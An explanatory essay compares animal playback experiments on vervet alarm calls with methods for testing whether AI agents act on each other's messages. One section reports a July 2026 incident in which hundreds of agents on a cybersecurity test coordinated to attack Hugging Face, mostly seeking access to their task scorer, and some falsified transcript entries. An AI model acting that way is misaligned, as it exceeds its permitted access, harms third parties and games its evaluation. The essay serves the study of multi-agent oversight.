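# Playback experiments as a test of whether AI agents heed each other's signals

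## Signals, receivers and the playback method

In a playback experiment, a researcher presents a recorded, altered or artificial signal to an animal and measures how the animal responds. The method dates to 1890, when Richard Garner recorded capuchin and rhesus monkeys on a phonograph and played the calls to monkeys in the zoos of Washington and New York, as Fischer, Noser and Hammerschmidt recount in *Bioacoustic Field Research* (2013). Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, have since made playback a standard way of finding out how a call affects the animals that hear it. People who build and test AI systems face a similar problem, because many of these systems consist of several agents that exchange messages, and it is often unclear whether the messages affect what the receiving agent does.

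A vervet monkey feeding on the ground hears another vervet give the alarm call for leopards and runs into a tree. In a hypothetical parallel, a team of software agents handles a company's payments. One of them, the executor, is about to check whether a manager has approved an invoice when a coordinating agent recommends paying at once. The executor pays without checking. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) starts from a similar case, in which an executor receives a recommendation to carry out an operation even though a policy prerequisite has not been met.

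A signal here is a call, movement or message that one individual or agent, the sender, produces and another, the receiver, can perceive. Biologists often use the word more narrowly. *Animal linguistics* (Berthet, Coye and colleagues, 2023) reserves it for behaviour that evolution has shaped for communication, which excludes a leopard's footprint, however informative. The paper describes animal signalling as a chain: an event puts the sender into an emotional or physiological state, the sender emits a signal, the receiver perceives it and acts, and the situation changes as a result. Someone who watches the whole chain cannot easily tell which part of it caused the receiver to act.

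### Rival explanations of a response

The monkey may have run because it saw the leopard, in which case it would have run without the call. Likewise, the executor may have had its own instructions to pay small invoices promptly, and would have paid even if the coordinator had sent nothing.

Perhaps any signal would have produced the same response. Any sudden noise from the bushes can startle a monkey. Similarly, a language model might take the arrival of a coordinator's message as its cue to stop checking and start acting, even if the message contains no advice.

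Arousal is harder to rule out. *Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now* (Fischer, 2020) traces the study of vervet calls to Peter Marler's interest in whether monkey calls are more than expressions of emotion. If they are only that, a call might frighten the monkeys that hear it, and a frightened monkey on open ground runs for a tree without having learned anything about leopards. A similar problem can arise with an AI agent, even if it feels nothing, because an urgent tone or an unusually long message may change its behaviour in some general way, regardless of what the message recommends.

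The remaining explanation is that the receiver used the content of the signal. The monkey ran into a tree because this call is associated with leopards, and the executor paid because the coordinator recommended payment. Ethologists do not start from this assumption, and Berthet and colleagues recommend Morgan's Canon, the rule that researchers should not attribute a behaviour to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. More than one explanation can also be true at once. A call may both startle a monkey and inform it, so a good experiment has to estimate how much each effect contributes.

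### How a playback experiment works

Researchers first record calls from known individuals in known circumstances and discard any that birdsong, insects or an overloaded microphone have spoilt. They equalise the loudness of the calls and check it at the distance from which the subjects will hear them. They also need a good number of recordings, because a single exemplar (one recording that stands for a whole class of calls) may have some oddity to which the animals respond. Researchers can also manipulate a recording or generate a sound artificially, and Johnson-Ulrich, Demartsev and colleagues (2023) distinguish both from natural recordings in *Directional speakers as a tool for animal vocal communication studies*.

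The researchers then remove the signal's original cause. For an alarm call, they make sure, as far as they can, that no predator is near. Fischer and colleagues note that such trials often follow a long calm spell, which works against the expected result. The monkey whose call they will play must be out of sight, and the hidden loudspeaker must stand where that monkey could plausibly be, sometimes up a tree. If a monkey runs under these conditions, it is not running from a leopard it has seen. Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler (1980) tested vervets this way in *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, and their experiment established playback as a tool for studying wild primates.

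In a playback experiment, one researcher usually operates the loudspeaker while another films. They play calls no more often than the animals would naturally hear them, since monkeys soon stop responding to alarms that predict nothing. They also balance the order of the sounds so that fading interest does not reduce responses to one sound more than to the others. Occasionally they run mock trials, in which they set everything up but play no sound, so that the animals do not learn to associate the preparations with a call. A subject may also be responding to a neighbour's flight and not to the loudspeaker, so some researchers test only animals that are well away from the rest of the group.

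Responses to playback mean little without controls, and the right control depends on the question. Deecke (2006), in *Studying Marine Mammal Cognition in the Wild*, illustrates this with killer whales and the harbour seals that some of them hunt. A test of whether killer whales alert their prey by calling should use a control recording in which the whales are silent but the background noise remains. A test of whether seals respond to killer whale calls in particular, rather than to any sound of similar loudness and pitch, needs a comparable sound as a control. Deecke suggests the social sounds of humpback whales, which pose no threat to seals. In both tests, the crew and running equipment must also be present during control trials, because animals may respond to them.

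Deecke finds designs most convincing when the same sound is the test in one trial and the control in another. Fischer and colleagues describe an example in which the same scream was played to a young Barbary macaque whose mother had made it and to another infant in the group whose mother had not. An acoustic oddity in the scream therefore could not explain a difference in response between the two kinds of trial.

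Finally, researchers score the responses, usually from video and ideally with the sound off, so that the scorer does not know what the animal heard. Many researchers treat the delay before a response as a measure of arousal or of motivation to attend, but the kind of response is better evidence about the call's content. With the vervets, scorers recorded whether the monkeys ran into trees, looked up or looked at the ground. Some studies also correct for a baseline by subtracting the time an animal looked towards the loudspeaker in the 20 seconds before the call from the time it did so in the 20 seconds after.

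Most of this carries over to software. Zhu runs the upstream agents once and freezes their output, so the message is in effect a recording. The executor then receives the original message, no message, or a placebo message (neutral text in the same format). Its model, tools, permissions and list of available actions stay the same, and a program checks the chosen action against fixed rules. The experimenter has a clear advantage over the ethologist because the executor can start from the same point for every version of the message, while a monkey that has heard an alarm carries the experience into the next trial.

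Removing the original cause of a signal can be harder with agents, because the executor's own instructions may already contain the relevant facts. Zhu therefore separates tasks in which the executor has a safe course of action without the message from tasks in which only the message supplies one.

### Presence effects and content effects

A presence effect is the change in behaviour that any signal of the right form causes, whatever its content. A content effect is the further change that a particular signal's content causes, measured against a matched signal with different or irrelevant content. To estimate both, an experimenter needs four conditions: no signal, a matched neutral signal, a signal about something else, and the real signal.

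| Comparison | With monkeys | With agents | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral signal against no signal | Everyday contact call against background noise | Placebo message against no message | The presence effect |
| Real signal against neutral signal | Leopard alarm against contact call | Recommendation to pay against placebo | The content effect, mixed with any difference in urgency or tone |
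| Real signal against signal about something else | Leopard alarm against eagle alarm | Recommendation to pay this invoice against one about another invoice | The content effect, with urgency and tone more nearly equal |
| Real signal against no signal | Leopard alarm against background noise | Recommendation to pay against no message | Presence and content effects together |

Suppose the executor pays without checking in 10 of 100 runs when no message arrives, in 25 when it receives a placebo, in 30 when it receives an urgent recommendation about another invoice, and in 70 when it receives the real recommendation. The presence effect is 25 − 10 = 15 percentage points. The content effect is 70 − 25 = 45 points against the placebo, or 70 − 30 = 40 points against the other recommendation. These two estimates differ by 5 points, possibly because both recommendations are urgent and the placebo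 is not. An experimenter who compared only the real recommendation with silence would find a difference of 60 points but could not separate the presence effect from the content effect.

None of the control conditions is perfectly neutral. An executor that normally hears from a coordinator may treat silence as a sign that something is wrong. A placebo can also be informative, if the receiver infers from it that the coordinator has no objection. Everyday calls make good neutral signals for animals partly because hearing them is not unusual. Johnson-Ulrich and colleagues, for example, used the close call as their control for meerkats, which give it all the time while foraging. A signal about something else may instead mislead the receiver and so make the content effect look larger than it is.

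### Codes and messages between AI agents

Playback-style tests of AI agents concern two different kinds of communication. One is emergent communication, in which agents develop their own code during training. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, explain that the symbols start with no meaning or rules of use and acquire both as the agents repeatedly play a game. A common example is the referential game. The sender sees two pictures, one marked as the target, and emits a symbol from a fixed alphabet. The receiver sees the symbol and the same pictures in random order, and has to pick the target. Both agents earn a reward if it picks correctly, and training adjusts them based on that reward. Nobody tells the agents what any symbol should stand for, so the researcher has to work out the meanings, much as an ethologist does with an unfamiliar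 species. Lazaridou and Baroni compare this task to linguistic fieldwork.

The other kind takes place between language-model agents. Each agent is a program built around a large language model, a system that generates text. The agent works under instructions for a particular role and often has access to tools. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, describes the usual arrangement, in which a planner proposes a strategy in text, a critic replies in text and a coder edits the plan. The experimenter can read the messages and knows what the words mean, but whether the receiver acts on them remains an open question.

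Language models can also exchange latent messages, which are internal numerical states passed directly from one model to another without text. Liu sorts them into three main types. Embeddings are the lists of numbers into which a model converts its input words, hidden states are the outputs of its intermediate layers, and a key-value cache is the stored record of earlier text that the model uses as it writes. Skipping the text can save computation and may preserve doubts and alternatives that the sender would have left out of a written message, but humans cannot read latent messages. They are mostly a research topic so far. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) describes deployed systems of several agents as coordinating only through natural language.

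With latent messages the difference between presence and content becomes very practical. To connect two models, engineers usually train an interface between them, and that training may itself improve the receiver. Better performance then does not show that the receiver used what the sender sent. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, define two quantities to separate the possibilities. If A stands for the receiver's accuracy, then

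system gain = A(matched message) − A(no message)

pairing gain = A(matched message) − A(message from another question)

The pairing gain is a content effect. Subtracting it from the system gain leaves A(message from another question) − A(no message), which is a presence effect. This difference can be negative if the wrong message confuses the receiver, so a mismatched message cannot replace the no-message condition. *LatBridge* (2026) also cautions that the two conditions can give different results.

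A mismatched message might still carry the right content if it comes from a question with the same answer. In one of its tests, *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore requires the substitute to come from a question with a different answer. The paper also uses all-zero messages and random messages with the same average and spread as real ones. The random messages address a possibility close to the arousal explanation, that the receiver responds to the magnitude of the incoming numbers.

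### Signalling, listening and the auditor

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages are statistically related to what the agent observes or does. Positive listening means that the messages an agent receives change its behaviour. Either can occur without the other. For example, an agent could truthfully announce every move to a partner that ignores it, and anyone who studied only the sender would wrongly conclude that the two were communicating.

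Positive listening is also a weaker property than it sounds. Lowe and colleagues formally define an agent as listening if some message leads it to behave differently from how it would behave on receiving a blank one. An agent that reacted identically to every message except a blank would qualify, although it would show a presence effect and no content effect. Their proposed measure, the causal influence of communication, varies the message and records how far the receiver's choice of action shifts. Overall success is even weaker evidence of listening. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that agents may do worse without a channel only because the channel's extra capacity had helped them to learn.

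These distinctions first matter to an auditor when something has gone wrong. Suppose the unapproved payment has gone through and the log contains the coordinator's recommendation. If the executor would have paid anyway, the fault lies in the executor, and rewriting the coordinator's instructions will achieve nothing. If any message at all would have set off the payment, better advice from the coordinator will not help either, and the auditor should look at how the executor handles incoming messages. Blocking the channel is not a safe remedy, because in other tasks the executor may need information from a colleague to act properly. As Zhu argues, a team's overall record of violations cannot show which of these situations occurred. Comparing the team with a single agent working alone cannot show this either, because the two differ in roles, context and sometimes tools, as well as in messages.

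Playback experiments also matter for routine oversight. Liu notes that the text passed between agents also serves as an audit log, and Lowe and colleagues hope that understanding agents' language will help humans see why agents make the decisions they do. Both uses depend on receivers acting on the content of the messages. Where the content effect is close to zero, an overseer who reads every message learns what the agents wrote but very little about why they acted. Latent messages provide no readable log, but an experimenter can still withhold or swap them and measure the response, as ethologists do with calls they cannot translate.

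## What observation alone can show

In the 1960s Thomas Struhsaker watched wild vervet monkeys in East Africa and described different alarm calls for their three main kinds of predator. Vervets typically chirp or bark at leopards and other ground predators, give a low "rraup" at eagles, and "chutter" at snakes. Struhsaker also noted that nearby monkeys responded in ways that suited each kind of predator. His records made it plausible, but could not establish, that the monkeys were using one another's calls.

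Suppose an observer records a hundred encounters with leopards, and in each one a single monkey calls and the rest climb trees. The rest may have acted on the call, seen the leopard themselves or copied whoever ran first. The records would look the same in all three cases, so another hundred encounters would not help. Precise timing would not help either, because a monkey that runs just after the call may have seen the leopard at the same moment as the caller. The three explanations predict different behaviour only when there is a call without a leopard or a leopard without a call. An observer has to wait for such a case, and one who hears an alarm call and sees no leopard cannot be sure that there is none.

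### How closely the calls match the predators

The other part of Struhsaker's account, that the calls differ by predator, has largely held up. In *Vervets revisited*, Price, Wadewitz and colleagues (2015) measured the pitch, length and other features of recorded calls, then tested how accurately a statistical classifier could use them to identify what the caller had been responding to. It matched 98.7% of 235 female alarm calls to the right kind of predator. When the team added similar-sounding calls from aggressive encounters within and between groups, accuracy fell to 71.4%.

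Of the alarm calls, those for eagles overlapped most with calls made during aggression. The classifier assigned 80 calls to the eagle category, but only 31 of them came from encounters with eagles, while 48 came from aggressive encounters. It was right about 155 of the 156 calls it assigned to leopards and other ground predators. These proportions depend on how many calls of each kind the sample contained. In a separate sample of barks from South African males, the classifier distinguished leopard encounters from aggression only slightly better than chance. The monkeys may hear differences that the measurements missed, though the researchers think this is unlikely.

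A vervet that hears a rraup therefore cannot always tell from the sound alone whether to expect an eagle. It may also need to notice whether a fight is under way, and Price and colleagues suggest that listeners may combine calls with such context. If they do, an appropriate response does not show how much the call contributed to it. Acoustic analysis can establish only positive signalling, since every monkey in earshot might still ignore the calls.

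### Messages that match actions but change nothing

Lowe and colleagues found AI agents in almost exactly that situation. Two agents play a long series of simple games. Both see two payoff tables, one for each agent, which list the reward for every combination of actions. One agent sends a symbol, the other sees it and sends one back, and then both act at once. The messages have no direct effect on the rewards. In the smallest games each agent has two actions and four symbols, and in larger versions it has four or eight actions. The agents' interests overlap only in part, but each could often gain from knowing the other's next move.

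When the payoffs stayed the same from game to game, the agents did not learn to signal. The researchers then drew new random payoffs for every game, which made each agent harder to predict, and the messages began to match the sender's actions. They measured this match with speaker consistency (SC), which is essentially the mutual information between an agent's message *m* and its own next action *a*:

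SC = Σ p(a, m) × log [ p(a, m) / ( p(a) × p(m) ) ]

The sum runs over every pairing of an action with a message. p(a, m) is how often the two occur together, while p(a) and p(m) are how often each occurs overall. The score is zero if knowing the message does not help predict the action. With two equally common actions and two messages, a message that always matched the action would score log 2, or about 0.69, and one that matched four times in five would score about 0.19.

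The agents in the two-action games scored 0.202, while agents that sent random messages scored close to zero. A plot of one pair's behaviour showed an agent clearly announcing its next move. By the measures most papers then used, these agents were communicating.

To find out whether the messages had any use, Lowe and colleagues trained new agents whose messages never arrived. Each agent sent a symbol as before, but the other received a random one in its place. Signalling could therefore bring no reward. The senders nevertheless matched their messages to their actions just as closely, with a score of 0.198. Average rewards were also practically the same, at 1.42 with scrambled messages and 1.43 without. The researchers tried two further variations, and speaker consistency came out as follows:

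| How the agents trained | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal messages | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The agents' design explains most of this. Each agent normally had a single neural network, whose internal layers fed one output for the action and another for the message. To choose actions well, the network had to represent games differently when they called for different actions. The message output used the same representation, so its symbols tended to divide the games along the same lines, even without being trained to do so. When the researchers gave messages and actions separate networks, consistency in the two-action games fell to 0.028. It remained somewhat higher with four actions,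 possibly because both networks still saw the same payoffs.

Similarly, a vervet's call and its flight may have a common cause. Price and colleagues raise the hypothesis that what a monkey perceives puts it into a broad emotional or motivational state, which triggers the call. If the same state also makes the monkey run, calling and running will occur together whether or not other monkeys are listening. A language-model agent's messages and actions may also have a common cause, since the same network usually produces both.

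The receivers in these games made little use of messages that predicted the sender's move, because they could already see both payoff tables and had little to gain from the messages. Lowe and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict an agent's action, and leaving out that agent's message did not significantly reduce the classifiers' accuracy, so the messages were informative but redundant. When the researchers changed the messages directly, the other agent's choice rarely shifted.

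Lowe and colleagues show that instantaneous coordination, a measure that compares one agent's messages with the *other* agent's actions, can miss real listening. Suppose one agent always announces its move truthfully and the other always makes the best reply. The best reply depends on the payoffs, which change at random, so over many games each announcement precedes each reply equally often. The measure is then zero, even though the second agent relies on every message.

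The measure can also indicate listening where there is none. Lowe and colleagues treat a positive result as sufficient evidence of listening, but it seems insufficient when both agents can see the same situation. If two vervets regularly spot the same predators, and one calls while the other runs, the calls of the first will correlate with the movements of the second even if the second is deaf.

Lowe and colleagues obtained the same pattern when they used a different training method and let the agents remember the previous five rounds. They expect that it could arise wherever messages and actions share internal layers, though they do not claim that it is common. Other studies have found agents that do communicate, but not through the content of their messages. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that passed information through the number of turns they took before ending a game, whatever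 they said, so decoding the symbols would not have revealed it.

### Calls that serve the caller

A signal may also affect the individual that produces it. Nunley (2026), in *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents*, simulated pairs of agents that must reach the right kind of cover before a predator strikes. Only one agent in each pair receives a warning of which cover is safe, so its partner must rely on its calls. Unlike in most simulations of this kind, each agent also hears itself, because its call feeds back into its own input a moment later. Nunley ran an evolutionary process more than 2,000 times and studied the 112 resulting agents that survived every attack in their evaluation.

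Three strategies accounted for 91 of these agents. Forty-four were "safety callers", which call once they have reached safe cover. Twenty-five were "alarm indicators", which call whenever a predator threatens. The other 22, the "self-regulatory callers", also call during a threat, but they need to hear their own calls in order to keep escaping. Nunley then blocked the agents' hearing in different ways and measured the average proportion of attacks that they survived:

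| Strategy | Cannot hear itself | Cannot hear its partner | Can hear neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety callers | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Alarm indicators | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Self-regulatory callers | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

The self-regulatory callers suffered most when they could not hear themselves. Their calls also guided their partners, since survival fell further when they could hear neither themselves nor each other. Some of the damage may come from the silence itself, because neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the alarm indicators also call throughout a threat and coped much better. However, each network had only five neurons, and Nunley notes that the call may have served as an external memory that a larger network would not need.

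To an observer, a self-regulatory caller looks much like any other animal raising the alarm, and only blocking the animals' hearing revealed the difference. Language-model agents may pose a similar problem, because what an agent writes to another agent usually remains in the text it reads before its next step. An agent that posts a plan may follow it more closely for having written it, even if no other agent takes notice.

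### Transcripts of language-model agents

Transcripts of language-model agents are much easier to interpret than vervet calls, and researchers have used them to classify what goes wrong when agents work together. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed a taxonomy called MAST by closely studying 150 transcripts. They then applied it to more than 1,600 transcripts from seven frameworks for building teams of agents. One of MAST's 14 kinds of failure is "ignored other agent's input", which makes up 1.9% of the failures they labelled. Because this is a share of failures rather than of messages, it does not measure how often agents heed what they receive.

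An annotator can apply this label only when a message visibly clashes with what the receiver does next. If an executor ignores its coordinator but happens to do what the coordinator advised, annotators can't tell from the transcript that it ignored the advice. An executor that considers the advice and rejects it for good reason, however, may look as if it ignored it. The expert annotators agreed closely on their labels (kappa = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But agreement about what a transcript contains doesn't show what the agent would have done without the message.

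Agreement between agents is just as hard to interpret. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identifies premature consensus and ignored corrections as sources of failure. Agents that agree quickly may have persuaded one another, or they may run on the same model and have reached the same answer independently. A successful exchange of messages also doesn't show that the agents used them, since *ToMAS* (2026) notes that agents often fail to combine what each of them knows even after such an exchange.

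Many systems also record the reasoning that an agent writes before it acts. This is useful evidence of why the agent responded as it did, of a kind that field observers of vervets could never have, but the stated reasoning may be wrong. In the MAST data, a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action accounts for 13.2% of labelled failures, about seven times the share for ignored input.

### A message board used by 1,200 agents

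An incident in July 2026 left an unusually full record of messages, actions and reasoning. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 began leaving messages for one another on an improvised board, and roughly 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, drew on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

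The investigators could establish authorship fairly easily. Of 100 randomly chosen messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to a particular agent or its script. They could often tell who had read a message too, but determining whether a reader had acted on it took more interpretation.

Agents' recorded reasoning can help show whether one agent copied another, as in the spread of personal mailboxes, folders where agents could leave messages for a particular colleague. The first clear example appeared on the evening of 9 July, and its owner announced it on the board. About five hours later, another agent set up its own. That agent's reasoning shows it devising the idea as a remedy for the overcrowded board, and METR believes it invented the mailbox independently, although the timing alone would suggest copying. The earliest clear case of copying that the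 investigators found came many hours later, when an agent inspected another's new mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the convention.

An agent's own account of who influenced whom can also be mistaken. The agent that founded the main board apparently believed that the others had discovered messaging at the same time, but METR thinks it had inspired them. The agents' similarity also makes influence harder to identify. Agents often seemed to understand messages too brief to make sense on their own, and METR suggests this may be because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Such agents might also do the same thing after reading a post because they would all have done it anyway, much as several vervets might run from a leopard they have all seen.

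Participation in the attack rose rapidly after one agent posted a breakthrough, until more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board had taken part. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour found that 97 wanted information about, or access to, the program that would score their tasks, and 25 were following another agent's assignment or a division of labour. An agent could fall into both groups.

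The number of agents that posts influenced could be higher or lower than that second figure. Some of the 25 might have joined without an assignment, since nearly all the agents had their own motive, and many of the other 75 might never have thought of the attack without reading about it on the board.

Evidence of influence is more persuasive when an agent changes course against its own interest. One agent had promised to run an experiment that would help the group but almost certainly ruin its own task, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. In its reasoning, the reluctant agent weighed the same considerations and decided to go ahead. A shared model or a common goal cannot easily explain this reversal, because the agent had both before the message arrived. Even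 so, it might have changed its mind without the reminder. METR is also unsure whether it reconstructed the message accurately, and its analysis does not make clear whether the agent ran the experiment.

The evidence had other weaknesses. METR had to estimate when most actions took place, which matters when the order of events is the main clue to influence. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, although every case the investigators found was a small test. AI agents did most of the analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. *How good are slop-vestigators?* reports that in a similar investigation of another message board, the best AI models tested recovered at most 51% of the findings.

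Better records would still not have shown what an agent would have done without a particular post. OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, so the investigators could not restart one of those agents just before it read a post, remove the post, and see whether it acted differently.

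## Playing alarm calls with no predator present

Struhsaker's observations could not show whether the calls themselves made vervets flee. Seyfarth and colleagues tested this by playing recorded alarm calls to wild vervets when no predator was present.

### The Amboseli experiment

The team spent 14 months with three groups of vervets, averaging about 24 animals each, in Amboseli National Park, Kenya. During 1,500 hours of observation, the researchers recorded as many calls as they could and noted who called, what prompted the call and how nearby monkeys responded. They then carried out 88 playbacks from a hidden loudspeaker, using leopard, eagle and snake alarms from known adults and juveniles. Struhsaker had described several other alarm calls, and Snowdon (2020), in *Vervet Monkey Alarm Calls*, credits the team with picking the three that differed most. This choice made any difference in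 response easier to detect, but it leaves open how well vervets distinguish calls that sound more alike.

Each playback had an audience of at least one adult male, two adult females and two younger monkeys. The team filmed them for 10 seconds before the call and 10 seconds after it. The team counted a trial as "looked up", for example, if at least one monkey spent longer looking up after the call than before it.

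Leopard alarms are naturally louder than eagle alarms, and eagle alarms are louder than snake alarms, so a monkey might respond only to loudness. To test this, the team played the calls at their natural volume in one set of trials and made the three types about equally loud in another. They also made a long and a short version of each type. The long versions averaged five units of sound and lasted 3.7 seconds, while the short ones had a single unit and lasted 0.3 seconds. The team systematically varied the order of the calls and the position of the loudspeaker, left at least 24 hours between playbacks to the same group, and waited at least 15 minutes after any natural alarm nearby. They used nearly every recording only once.

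When the monkeys were on the ground, they responded as follows:

| Call played | Trials | Ran into a tree | Ran into cover | Looked up | Looked down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 19 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Eagle | 14 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Snake | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

And when they were already in trees:

| Call played | Trials | Climbed higher | Ran out of the tree | Looked up | Looked down |
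|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 10 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Eagle | 17 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 12 |
| Snake | 9 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

These figures add up to 52 trials on the ground and 36 in trees, but the text of *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls* gives 50 and 38. Both pairs total 88, so the team may have classified two trials inconsistently. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, which is too small to affect the main results.

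Snake calls had the clearest effect. They made at least one monkey on the ground look down in 14 of 19 trials, significantly more often than either of the other calls. The evidence that leopard calls send monkeys into trees is weaker. They did so significantly more often than snake calls, but the difference from eagle calls was not significant at the usual 5% level. Eagle calls made monkeys in trees look down in 12 trials and up in 11, which is hard to interpret. They may have looked down because a monkey about to leave a tree checks where it will land.

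### How many monkeys ran

In 11 of the 19 leopard trials on the ground, no monkey ran into a tree. The other eight trials had at least one runner each, but the table does not show how many. Suppose that exactly five monkeys were on the ground in every leopard trial, making 95 in all. Anywhere from 8 to 40 of them could have run, or between 8% and 42%. If each monkey decided independently and had the same probability *p* of running, then

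1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ = 8/19

which gives a *p* of about 0.10. A one-in-ten chance per monkey would thus be enough to produce a runner in 42% of trials. The same arithmetic applies to a message sent to five software agents, where the share of runs in which any agent complies can be several times the rate at which each agent complies.

Because the count is of trials in which at least one monkey ran, copying cannot explain why more leopard trials than snake trials had a runner: the first monkey to run has nobody to copy. The monkeys also could not have been responding to further alarms from their own group, since a monkey answered the loudspeaker with its own alarm in only one trial.

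### What the controls ruled out

A real predator might have been nearby by chance in a few trials, but it would have had to be the right kind each time to produce this pattern.

The team varied the length and loudness of the calls to test the arousal explanation. If the calls conveyed only how frightened the caller was, responses should have depended on features like these, which reflect fear. Instead, the main differences between responses to leopard, eagle and snake calls persisted regardless of call length or the caller's age and sex, and after the team had equalised loudness. The team concluded that only the acoustic structure of the call types was both necessary and sufficient to explain these differences.

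Arousal was a serious alternative explanation. In the same year, other researchers reported that California ground squirrels had separate alarms for aerial and land predators. They described the calls and responses but did not play the calls back. As Snowdon recounts, later work showed that the squirrels also gave the "aerial" alarm to a land predator noticed only when it was close to the burrow, and the "terrestrial" alarm to a hawk that was not hunting, so urgency explained the calls better than predator type did.

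The vervets' responses also depended on where they were. Eagle calls sometimes sent monkeys on the ground into bushes and brought monkeys in trees down, and both moves make sense when an eagle may be about to attack. Leopard calls never drove a monkey out of a tree. A reflex that tied each call to one fixed movement would not produce this pattern. Fischer reports a colleague's remark that the played-back calls sounded like a monkey in a tin can, so the sound quality, if anything, probably made the experiment less likely to work.

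The experiment did not rule out every other explanation. All three sounds were alarm calls, and the only comparison with silence was the 10 seconds before each playback. The experiment could therefore show a content effect, a difference between the effects of one alarm and another, but it could not properly measure the presence effect. Monkeys of every age looked towards the loudspeaker and scanned their surroundings more after all three alarms. They might have done the same after a harmless contact call or an antelope's bark.

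The results are also compatible with each call producing its own kind of fear, which then triggers a suitable escape. In a companion paper, quoted in Fischer's *Primate vocal production and the riddle of language evolution* (2016), the team acknowledged that responses alone are limited evidence of what a call means. Researchers later adopted the term "functional reference" for calls that work as if they named something, though critics doubt the concept is useful.

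### The repetition at Samara

The experiment inspired similar work on many other species, but more than thirty years passed before anyone repeated it with vervets. Ducheminsky's master's thesis, *Alarm calls of vervet monkeys* (2013), reports an attempt at Samara, a private game reserve in South Africa. The results also appeared in a journal article, *Responses of vervet monkeys in large troops to terrestrial and aerial predator alarm calls* (Ducheminsky, Henzi and Barrett, 2014).

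The study lasted a year and involved two troops, which had about 70 and 55 members at the start. To get enough recordings, Ducheminsky showed the monkeys a stuffed caracal (a medium-sized wild cat) and a model eagle-owl, and also recorded calls during natural encounters. The experiment consisted of 62 playbacks of alarms for land and aerial predators. It included no snake alarms, because the monkeys rarely gave them and often ignored snakes they had seen.

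Much of the design followed the Amboseli study, including the hidden loudspeaker, the long and short calls and the gap of at least a day between playbacks to the same troop. But the Samara monkeys were too spread out for Ducheminsky to wait for five at a time, so the cameras filmed whichever animals were visible, on average 2.4 per trial. Ducheminsky scored each monkey separately. An avoidance response counted as fitting if it suited both the predator and the monkey's location, and as unfitting otherwise. Ducheminsky also recorded how monkeys responded to natural alarms from their own troop.

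| First response | To playback | To natural alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting avoidance | 22 (14%) | 17 (13%) |
| Unfitting avoidance | 18 (12%) | 15 (11%) |
| Look towards the sound | 94 (61%) | 65 (48%) |
| No visible response | 20 (13%) | 39 (29%) |
| Total | 154 | 136 |

Of the 154 responses to playback, 114 involved no avoidance, and most of those were looks towards the loudspeaker. No monkey responded first by looking where the predator would be, such as up at the sky after an aerial alarm. When monkeys did take evasive action, it was about as likely to suit the predator as not. Neither the type of call nor whether the monkey was on the ground or in a tree made a significant difference.

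The loudspeaker is unlikely to explain these weak results. Appropriate avoidance was no more common after natural alarms, which monkeys usually gave with a real threat nearby.

The monkeys clearly heard the recordings and paid attention to them. After vervet alarms, they looked or took evasive action in 134 of 154 cases (87%), and about three-quarters of first responses included a startle, a sudden jerk of the body with a rapid turn of the head. Ducheminsky also played other sounds for comparison, including human shouts, baboon and antelope barks, bird calls and vervet grunts. After these, the monkeys looked towards the loudspeaker in 32 of 88 cases (36%) and never startled. Some of these sounds were other species' alarm calls, so the vervets did not startle at just any abrupt noise.

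This is more than a presence effect, because vervet alarms had an effect that other sounds did not. The monkeys may have learned to associate these calls with danger, or the calls may be better at startling vervets. The results contain no evidence that the monkeys used the difference between a land alarm and an aerial alarm.

That negative result is based on only 40 evasive responses, of which 22 (55%) were fitting. Even if all 40 were independent, the data would be compatible with a true rate of about 40% to 70%. The responses were probably not independent, because in one trial nine monkeys reacted together, in what Ducheminsky describes as textbook fashion. If all nine reactions counted as fitting, that playback alone supplied nine of the 22.

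### Why the results differed

The Amboseli and Samara figures can't be compared directly, because 8 in 19 is a share of trials and 22 in 154 is a share of monkeys. At Samara, 14% of monkeys showed avoidance that fitted the call, which is within the range of 8% to 42% worked out above for monkeys running into trees at Amboseli. The two populations may therefore have differed less in how often they fled than in how well their responses matched the call.

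Distance explains part of the behaviour at Samara. The monkeys were on average 32 metres from the loudspeaker, and nearer monkeys were more likely to take evasive action. A distant alarm suggests a distant predator, and fleeing from it wastes feeding time. Ducheminsky says that the Amboseli monkeys heard calls from only about 15 metres. However, Seyfarth and colleagues' paper in *Science* gives 15 metres as the average distance of the cameras and does not state the loudspeaker's distance, so the size of the difference between the sites is uncertain.

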